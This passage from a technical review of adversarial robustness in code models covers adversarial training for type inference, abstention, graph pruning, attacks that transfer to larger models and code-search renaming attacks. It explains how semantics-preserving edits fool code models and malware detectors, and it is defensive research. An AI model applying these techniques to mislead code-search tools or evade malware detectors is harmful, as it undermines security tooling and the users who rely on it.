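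Even the type of network mattered less than its input. BinShot and Trex both build on BERT, a standard language model, but Trex also learns from short traces that approximate how the code runs. After small rewrites such as swapping registers and substituting equivalent instructions, recall fell to 0.271 for BinShot but only to 0.831 for Trex. Uhm and colleagues suggest that the traces made Trex more robust.

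They did not train any model adversarially, and the six models differ in more than their inputs, so their study can't confirm the conjecture about code2seq. But given their results, it is unsurprising that one training method gives different results with different architectures. The study also suggests that choosing an input that known edits leave unchanged would defend against those edits and take less computation than adversarial training.

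### Type inference: a much smaller gain

Bielik and Vechev tried adversarial training on five architectures that predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript. Robustness is again the share of positions where no attempted modification produces a wrong type. The figures are medians of three runs, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: adversarial | Robustness: normal | Robustness: adversarial |
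|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 87.5 | 44.9 | 51.9 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| GCN | 82.6 | 81.9 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| GNT | 89.3 | 88.3 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| GGNN | 86.7 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 57.9 |

DeepTyper is an LSTM with an added layer that links variables of the same name. The last three models are graph neural networks. GGNN gains 5.8 points, while GCN gains 0.2, far less than the standard deviation of 3.1 across its runs. Even in the best result, the model is either already wrong or can be made wrong by an attack at 42% of positions.

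Bielik and Vechev conclude that adversarial training alone is insufficient for code. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for their experiment, because their inner search was weak. For each prediction, they tried 20 randomly sampled modifications per epoch in training, without using gradients, and 1,300 in testing. If a random modification has a 0.2% chance of breaking a prediction, 20 tries will find a break about 4% of the time and 1,300 tries about 93%. Fresh samples in each of the 10 to 20 epochs narrow this gap but do not close it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, by contrast, tested against one change, using roughly the same search as in training.

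Their score is also more lenient, because F1 gives credit for a partly correct method name, while the type inference study counts a position as non-robust if even one of 1,300 attempts succeeds. The difference between the two studies' results is therefore partly due to how they tested robustness, and the type inference results are probably closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

### Abstaining, cutting and training in turns

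Bielik and Vechev's remedy is to make the problem easier before adversarial training starts. The model can abstain from some predictions, and those it does make should depend on as little of the program as possible.

**Abstaining.** The model gets one extra label, "abstain", and a loss taken from earlier work on uncertain predictions:

$$\ell = -\log\left(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\right)$$

Here p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct type, p_abstain is the probability it gives to abstaining, and o sets the reward for a correct guess. Training starts with o equal to the number of labels, which is nine. A model that gives 0.3 to the correct type and nothing to abstaining then has a loss of −log 2.7, or about −1. Abstaining completely gives a loss of 0, so guessing is better. Training gradually lowers o to 1, where the same guess has a loss of 1.2 and abstaining still gives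 0, so the model should answer only when it is nearly certain. If training started with o = 1, the model could learn to abstain from everything, because that already gives the lowest possible loss. After training, a threshold on p_abstain sets how sure the model must be before it answers.

A model can infer that a call to `parseInt` returns a number from the function's name and perhaps the number of arguments. The names of variables elsewhere are irrelevant, but an ordinary network lets them influence the prediction. In a graph network, information travels only along edges, the links between nodes, so removing an edge can prevent this influence.

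The method first measures how much each node matters, using the size of the loss gradient at that node. It then looks for the smallest set of edge kinds that still connects the important nodes to the node whose type the model must predict. An edge's kind consists of the edge's type and the types of the two nodes it joins, so the method keeps or removes all edges of one kind together, in every program. Bielik and Vechev write the problem as a flow through pipes:

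$$\min \sum_q c_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le f_{st}\le c_{\phi(s,t)},\qquad r_v+\sum_s f_{sv}=\sum_t f_{vt}$$

The capacity of edge kind q is c_q, the flow from node s to node t is f_st, and φ(s,t) is the kind of the edge from s to t. Each important node v supplies an amount r_v proportional to its importance, and the predicted node absorbs the total. The second constraint requires the flow out of a node to equal the flow into it plus the amount it supplies. Any edge kind whose capacity comes out as zero can be removed.

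In the paper's example, the model must predict a type at node 1, and node 6 has an importance of 0.7. Node 6 sends 70 units through node 3 to node 1. The optimal solution gives a capacity of 70 to the two kinds of edge on that route and zero to the rest, which removes a whole branch of the tree. One unneeded edge remains elsewhere because it is the same kind as an edge on the route. Since all the quantities are whole numbers, the problem is an integer linear program, and a standard solver solves it in under a second.

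The trainer then runs adversarial training on the reduced graphs, measures importance again and tries to remove more edge kinds, repeating this until the set stops shrinking. Fewer edits can now affect each prediction, so a random search wastes fewer tries.

**Training several models in turn.** A single cautious model answers only 17% to 20% of the questions. The method writes that model's answers into the programs as known types, removes those positions from the training data and trains another model on the rest. The second model can use the new information, for example to infer that a variable assigned from `parseInt` must be a number. This repeats until a new model adds no predictions. It took seven models for GNT and eight for GGNN, and coverage rose to about 30%. Because each model depends on the ones before it, they can't be trained in parallel, and ten models take about ten times as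 long as one.

### What 99% and 67% mean

With the strictest setting, the GNT models reach 99.98% robustness and the GGNN models 99.01%. These scores count abstaining as a success, and the models abstain on about 70% of positions. A model that never answered would score 100%. The more useful breakdown follows each position through the attack:

| | GNT | GGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Positions answered correctly before an attack | 29.3% | 30.6% |
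| Of these, correct under every modification tried | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Of these, some modification makes the model abstain but none makes it wrong | 10.0% | 23.9% |
| Of these, some modification makes the model wrong | 0.0% | 0.06% |

GNT gives a correct answer that no attack could remove at about 26% of all positions, and GGNN does so at about 23%. An attacker can make the models abstain fairly often but can almost never make them predict a wrong type. For a tool that feeds its predictions into other software, abstaining is usually better than giving a wrong answer. But an attacker trying to evade a malware detector may only need to make it abstain.

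When every position needs a prediction, a final model that cannot abstain handles whatever the cautious models left. GGNN's robustness then reaches 67.0%, against 57.9% for adversarial training alone, and GNT's reaches 62.3%, against 50.0%. These gains are larger than those from adversarial training, which supports the diagnosis that dependence on the whole program was a large part of the problem. But Bielik and Vechev report only the combined gain, so the edge cutting may have contributed less than the extra models. Even with GGNN, a third of positions remain open to attack or are wrong from the start.

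### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Image researchers usually find that robustness lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. Adversarial training has the same effect in type inference, where all five architectures lose 0.6 to 1.3 points. Compared with normal training, the full remedy lowers GNT's accuracy by 2.7 points but raises GGNN's by 1.0. For method names, however, F1 on unmodified inputs rises in seven of eight cases, by as much as 7.5 points, and falls by 0.1 in the eighth.

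| | Method names | Type inference |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a sequence of subtokens | one of nine labels |
| Score after normal training | F1 of 29 to 41 | accuracy of 83% to 89% |
| Training loss | 40% original program, 60% altered | worst altered program found |
| Training data | 150,000 methods | about 1,000 programs with 140,000 positions |
| Words and edits | gradient search | 20 random modifications |

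The loss may well explain the difference. Ramakrishnan and colleagues added the clean term to protect ordinary performance and chose its weight with a grid search, whereas Bielik and Vechev's objective has no such term. Room for improvement may matter too. A model with an F1 of 29 probably relies on more misleading patterns that varied examples can correct, such as one familiar variable name, than a classifier that is right 88% of the time.

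In an early version of the method-name study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found signs of such a change using integrated gradients, a technique that assigns each input token a share of the credit for a prediction. In adversarially trained models, keywords and operators received more credit, while brackets, punctuation and numbers received less. For a one-line Java method, both the normal and the adversarially trained model correctly predicted `set_blocks`, but the second relied more on the keyword `this` and less on the parentheses. This is consistent with the idea that training removed some accidental cues. The evidence is only suggestive, because researchers still disagree about how well such techniques explain a network's predictions.

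The effect of data size is harder to judge. The two studies have a similar number of labelled predictions, but the type-inference predictions come from roughly 150 times fewer separate pieces of code. Altered copies should help most when programs are scarce, so judging by data size alone, the type models should have gained accuracy, but they didn't.

The large gains in clean F1 don't appear reliably for method names either. Jia and colleagues saw no such gain from standard adversarial training of a similar seq2seq model on Python functions. More updates can't fully explain the earlier gains, because augmentation also doubled the number of programs per epoch and added at most a point for either model. The most likely causes are a clean term in the loss and a steady supply of new variants. An easy way to test the first would be to add a clean term to the loss for the type-inference models.

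## Applying the method to large and code-generating models

Many newer code models have billions of weights and write whole functions, unlike the small networks in the main min-max experiments. The min-max objective can apply to them too, but each search for an adversarial input takes much longer, and changing the input may also change the correct output.

### Searching through a larger network

Every candidate edit needs at least one pass through the network. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) measured 0.0015 to 0.0032 seconds per prediction for small models such as CodeBERT, which has 125 million weights, and 0.167 seconds for Code Llama, which has 7 billion. At those speeds, comparing eight altered versions of each of 150,000 programs would take about an hour with the small models and 56 hours with Code Llama. Choosing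 the words by gradient also needs a backward pass, which takes at least as long as a forward pass, so a full refresh with Code Llama would take about a week. Larger batches or more processors would shorten these times, but Code Llama would still be much slower than the small models.

Memory is another limit. Dipongkor and colleagues could not train all of Code Llama's weights on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, so they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here equal to 0.24% of the model. LoRA makes the weight update much less demanding but helps little with the search, because the input gradient still has to pass through all 7 billion weights.

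Outsiders usually can't compute that gradient, and searching without it takes many calls to the model. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the black-box attack CodeAttack to Voyage-code-3, a commercial model that matches programs to search queries. Attacking 1,000 query-program pairs took about 10.8 million calls, which would be impractical to repeat in every training epoch.

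### When the correct output depends on the edit

If a model predicts types, renaming a variable leaves the correct answer alone. If the model writes code, the answer may have to change. *CodeFort* illustrates this with a function that finds the largest divisor of a number. The prompt ends with the first line below, and the model should write the other two:

```python
for i in reversed(range(n)):
    if n % i == 0:
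        return i
```

If an edit renames `i` to `b` in the prompt, the completion must use `b` as well. If it renames a recursive function, the completion must use the new name in any recursive call. *CodeFort* calls such edits context-sensitive. Edits that leave the correct completion unchanged, such as swapping a word in a comment for a synonym, are context-free.

With x for the prompt and y for the correct completion, the min-max objective becomes

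$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^{k}}\; -\sum_{j=1}^{|q(y)|}\log p_\theta\bigl(\underbrace{q(y)_j}_{\text{label depends on }q}\,\big|\; q(x),\, q(y)_{<j}\bigr)\right]$$

Here q(y)_j is token j of the edited completion, and q(y)_{<j} is the tokens before it. The transformation q edits the prompt and completion together so names stay consistent. For a context-free edit, q(y) is y. Using y for a context-sensitive edit would train the model to write `i` where no variable of that name exists.

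The changing label also distorts the search. Suppose the completion has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of 1.05. If a five-token name replaces a one-token name that occurs twice, the completion grows to 18 tokens. The loss then rises to 1.90 even if the model still gives every token a probability of 0.9. A search that maximises the total loss would favour long names whether or not they lower these probabilities. Averaging the loss over the tokens removes this bias.

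A high loss doesn't always mean a wrong program, either. Most programming problems have many correct solutions, and the model may assign a higher probability to one that differs from y. *CodeFort* therefore defines robustness by whether the finished function passes its tests after every permitted edit. But test results provide no gradient, and getting them requires a forward pass for each token the model generates, then running the program. Computing the loss on a known solution takes only one forward pass, so the loss is more practical for the search, and the tests are better suited to evaluation.

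Adversarial training can also teach a model to imitate the attack. Code-generating models normally learn to predict every token of a program, including any dead code or typing errors that the trainer inserted. *CodeFort* avoids this by leaving the inserted tokens out of the loss, so the model still reads them but isn't trained to produce them.

### How robust larger models are

Dipongkor and colleagues tested seven pre-trained models on authorship attribution, which means identifying which of several known programmers wrote a piece of code. For the robustness test, they used solutions by 198 authors to problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site. At least one model identified the author correctly for 4,072 of these solutions. GPT-4o then rewrote each of those 4,072 in 28 ways, for example by changing the loops or the naming style, which gave 114,016 programs.

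LeetCode's tests accepted only 47,716 of them, or 42%. A parser then checked that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other, which left 35,498 valid samples. The table shows how often, in percent, these samples made each model name the wrong author. The last column covers only programs that all six models listed there had attributed correctly.

| Model | Weights | All valid samples | Shared programs only |
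|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 15.72 | 10.96 |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 16.64 | 11.22 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 17.83 | 13.40 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 17.92 | 11.77 |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 25.42 | 16.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 28.74 | 19.20 |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 56.57 | not reported |

The four smallest models were the hardest to fool. Code Llama's result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Dipongkor and colleagues trained only a tiny part of it for this task, which they suggest as a reason it did poorly. Without Code Llama, the trend is based on six models that also differ in design and pre-training. Dipongkor and colleagues put more weight on which features a model uses than on its size. The smallest models used many kinds of token, so they still had plenty of other evidence when an edit changed one kind, while the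 larger models relied on a few.

The two ContraBERT models are versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with contrastive pre-training on harmlessly altered programs. They did one or two points better than the originals on the full set of samples.

Authorship attribution is also an odd task for measuring robustness, because the label depends on style and the rewrites deliberately change style while preserving behaviour. A model that stops recognising an author after GPT-4o has restructured the code may have lost evidence it was right to use. In a task such as clone detection, changing the answer after such a rewrite would be an error.

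These rates are far from the worst case, since GPT-4o made its edits without consulting the models under attack. Dipongkor and colleagues also tested the five smaller models with ALERT, which does consult the model as it searches for renamings. ALERT's renamings succeeded in 67% to 80% of cases, compared with 18% to 25% for GPT-4o's, so the smaller models are much less robust than GPT-4o's edits suggested.

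*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports "substantial fragility" in larger models too, including Qwen3-Coder, when they predict a program's output after one of five kinds of edit that don't change its behavior. It argues that more data and larger models won't solve the problem, because nothing in ordinary training enforces the formal meaning of code. The fragility was measured, but the claim about scaling is a forecast that a comparison of existing models can't settle.

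### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker without access to a model can compute an edit on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, tested this with an attack called HABITAT. It uses small models to choose the three places in a program where hiding the code most changes the model's internal representation. At each place it inserts one of six harmless additions, such as a loop that never runs, an unused variable or a comment. It learns by trial and error which addition works best at each place.

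Li and Tang built these programs using CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, then gave the programs to three larger models. The table shows the range of success rates, in percent, across the three small models.

| Larger model | Programs from the authorship task | Programs from the defect task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 16.84–41.58 | 55.61–64.56 |
| StarCoder | 6.72–9.90 | 3.16–9.09 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 6.93–15.79 | 15.82–25.67 |

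The larger models did not perform the original tasks, however. Li and Tang gave them the original and altered programs and asked whether the two were functionally equivalent, telling them to ignore code that never runs. An attack succeeded if the model answered no. Since the correct answer was always yes, a model that always answered yes would appear perfectly robust, and StarCoder's low rates could partly reflect a bias toward yes. Including pairs of programs that differ in function would have revealed such a bias. Li and Tang also did not compare the attack with randomly placed insertions on the larger models, so it is unclear how much of CodeLlama's 64.56% comes from the search on the small model.

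Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer. They renamed identifiers in irrelevant functions so that a small model, CodeT5+, would rate those functions as good matches for a search query. They used the model's gradient to choose the new names, favouring words similar to those in the query and keeping the program's naming style. They then gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro a description and a set of functions, and asked which function matched. Altering just two of the wrong functions lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 94.6% to 77.0% and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 95.0% to 78.0%, averaged over five programming languages. Neither is its maker's latest model, but both are much more capable than CodeT5+.

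Much of this loss in accuracy came from misleading words rather than from anything specific to CodeT5+. Without the gradient, the attack still lowered both models' accuracy to about 84%, so the small model's gradient accounts for six or seven of the roughly 17 points lost.

The same attack sharply worsened the rankings of dedicated code-search models when Wang and colleagues altered 10% of the wrong candidates separately for each query. Voyage-code-3's mean reciprocal rank fell from 87.1 to 9.5. In a more realistic test, all queries shared one collection of 500 programs, 20 of which were altered. Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times the size of CodeT5+, fell from 81.2 to 66.8 in this test.

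### What transfer means for a defender

In theory, min-max training covers any transferred edit in the permitted set, but in practice its search follows one model's gradients and may miss damaging edits that a search using another model's gradients could easily find. An outsider could then find these edits without seeing the trained model's weights. STRATA exposed a gap of this kind in code2seq by choosing names without using that model's gradients.

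Wang and colleagues' attempted defences failed in a different way. They fine-tuned CodeT5+ to rank adversarial programs below the correct ones, using either adversarial examples alone or a mix of adversarial examples and ordinary training data. They don't describe regenerating the examples as the weights change. The last three columns of the table show how much an attack raised the similarity between a query and the wrong program, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

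| Fine-tuning | Mean reciprocal rank, no attack | Attack made on the original CodeT5+ | Attack made on OASIS, another model | New attack on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 39.90 | 22.25 | – |
| Adversarial examples only | 34.1 | −22.70 | −15.70 | 7.14 |
| Mixed with ordinary data | 72.3 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 34.70 |

Mixed fine-tuning kept the model's accuracy and nearly stopped the old attacks, including those from a model not used in the training. But a new search for attacks against the updated weights recovered 87% of the original effect, and the adversarial programs it found also transferred to OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3. Retraining on a fixed set of adversarial examples has the same weakness. Fine-tuning only on adversarial examples gave real protection, but halved the quality of the model's search results.

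A defender should therefore test a model with new attacks on its own weights as well as with attacks from other models. Transfer could also help with training, since a small model could search for edits quickly and a large model could train on the results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the edits that worked best on CodeT5+ also tended to work best on larger models. The small model would have to change along with the large one, though, or its edits would become less effective. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Tang tried training this way.

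### Training without a worst-case search

Work on larger models mostly replaces the inner maximisation with training on a variety of altered programs. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, which regards such augmentation as the main emerging defence, describes a "fidelity-diversity dilemma", in which more varied and complex edits teach the model more but are more likely to break the program. Training on too many strange programs can also make the model worse at ordinary code. In the authorship study, 58% of GPT-4o's rewrites failed LeetCode's tests. Newer models probably break fewer programs, but anyone training on their rewrites would still need to test them.

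*CodeFort* chooses its edits at random and combines the masked loss with a penalty for changing predictions on tokens the edit left unchanged. On CodeGen models, which are now several years old, this raised the average pass rate under perturbation from 14.79% to 21.74%. It also cut the share of normal performance lost to syntax edits, such as renaming variables, from 95% to 55%. This is a large improvement for a method without search, but the trained models remained fragile.

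In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) altered the written instructions instead of the code, using typing errors, synonyms and rephrased sentences. They fine-tuned six models on 33 datasets each. Training on altered instructions usually reduced the performance lost to such changes by 4% to 6%, but typically lowered the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 1% to 3%. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) proposes training malware detectors on programs rewritten by language models, which attackers also use to avoid detection.

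Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, go a step further and train the model to write the equivalent programs itself. In the first stage, the model receives a program and produces a variant. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn a higher reward, uses

$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the variant compiles}] + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{its outputs match the original's on the tests}]$$

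where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and α and β are fixed weights. Exact copies don't count. The second stage trains the model to follow editing instructions. When it later receives a task, it first rewrites the program in an equivalent form and then makes the requested edit.

Unlike min-max training, this approach has no adversary. The reward depends on equivalence, regardless of how difficult the variant is for the model, so renaming one variable can earn as much reward as restructuring the whole program.

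To test robustness, Li and colleagues altered the comments, syntax and formatting of problems from EditBench, a set of real editing tasks. They compared SemRep with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same 32-billion-weight model, QwQ-32B, and the same number of training steps for both. Consistency is the share of problems whose test results stayed the same after the alteration. All figures are percentages.

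| Model | Solved, original problems | Solved, altered problems | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.93 | 47.22 | 76.85 |
| QwQ-32B, fine-tuned | 53.70 | 50.93 | 75.00 |
| GPT o4-mini | 57.41 | 53.70 | 83.33 |
| SemRep (QwQ-32B) | 57.41 | 53.70 | 88.89 |

SemRep's consistency is almost 14 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. The abstract gives a robustness gain of 6.7% over fine-tuned baselines, but that number matches the relative gap to o4-mini. But SemRep's success rate fell 3.7 points on the altered problems, the same drop as for the untrained QwQ-32B and slightly more than for the fine-tuned version. It solved more altered problems mainly because it had solved more of the originals.

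The percentages fit a test set of 108 problems. If the set was that size, SemRep solved only three more altered problems than the fine-tuned model, which could easily be chance. The difference in consistency would be 15 problems, which is less likely to be chance. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so running each model twice on the unaltered problems would show how many results change even without alterations. No one searched for edits that would hurt SemRep in particular, so its worst-case robustness is unknown.

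### Current use

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no large code model trained on worst-case, behaviour-preserving edits regenerated throughout training, so this section cannot report the scale or compute used for the full method on such models. Companies may use it without publishing the details, but published uses are limited to much smaller networks. A 2025 review by Asgari and colleagues still listed code generation and black-box language models among the areas where even robustness testing needed more work.

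Some recent projects train large code models against an opponent that keeps learning. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that expose their bugs. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge et al., 2026) trains code reviewers with 7 and 9 billion weights against an adapting attacker on one machine with four GPUs. Repeated adversarial training is thus feasible at this size, at least when LoRA limits the number of weights to update. However, the attacker in *Peer Pressure* changes what the program does. An experiment with edits that preserve the program's behavior would need a transformation tool in place of that attacker. It would also need a comparison with random edits to show whether the search is worth the extra computation.
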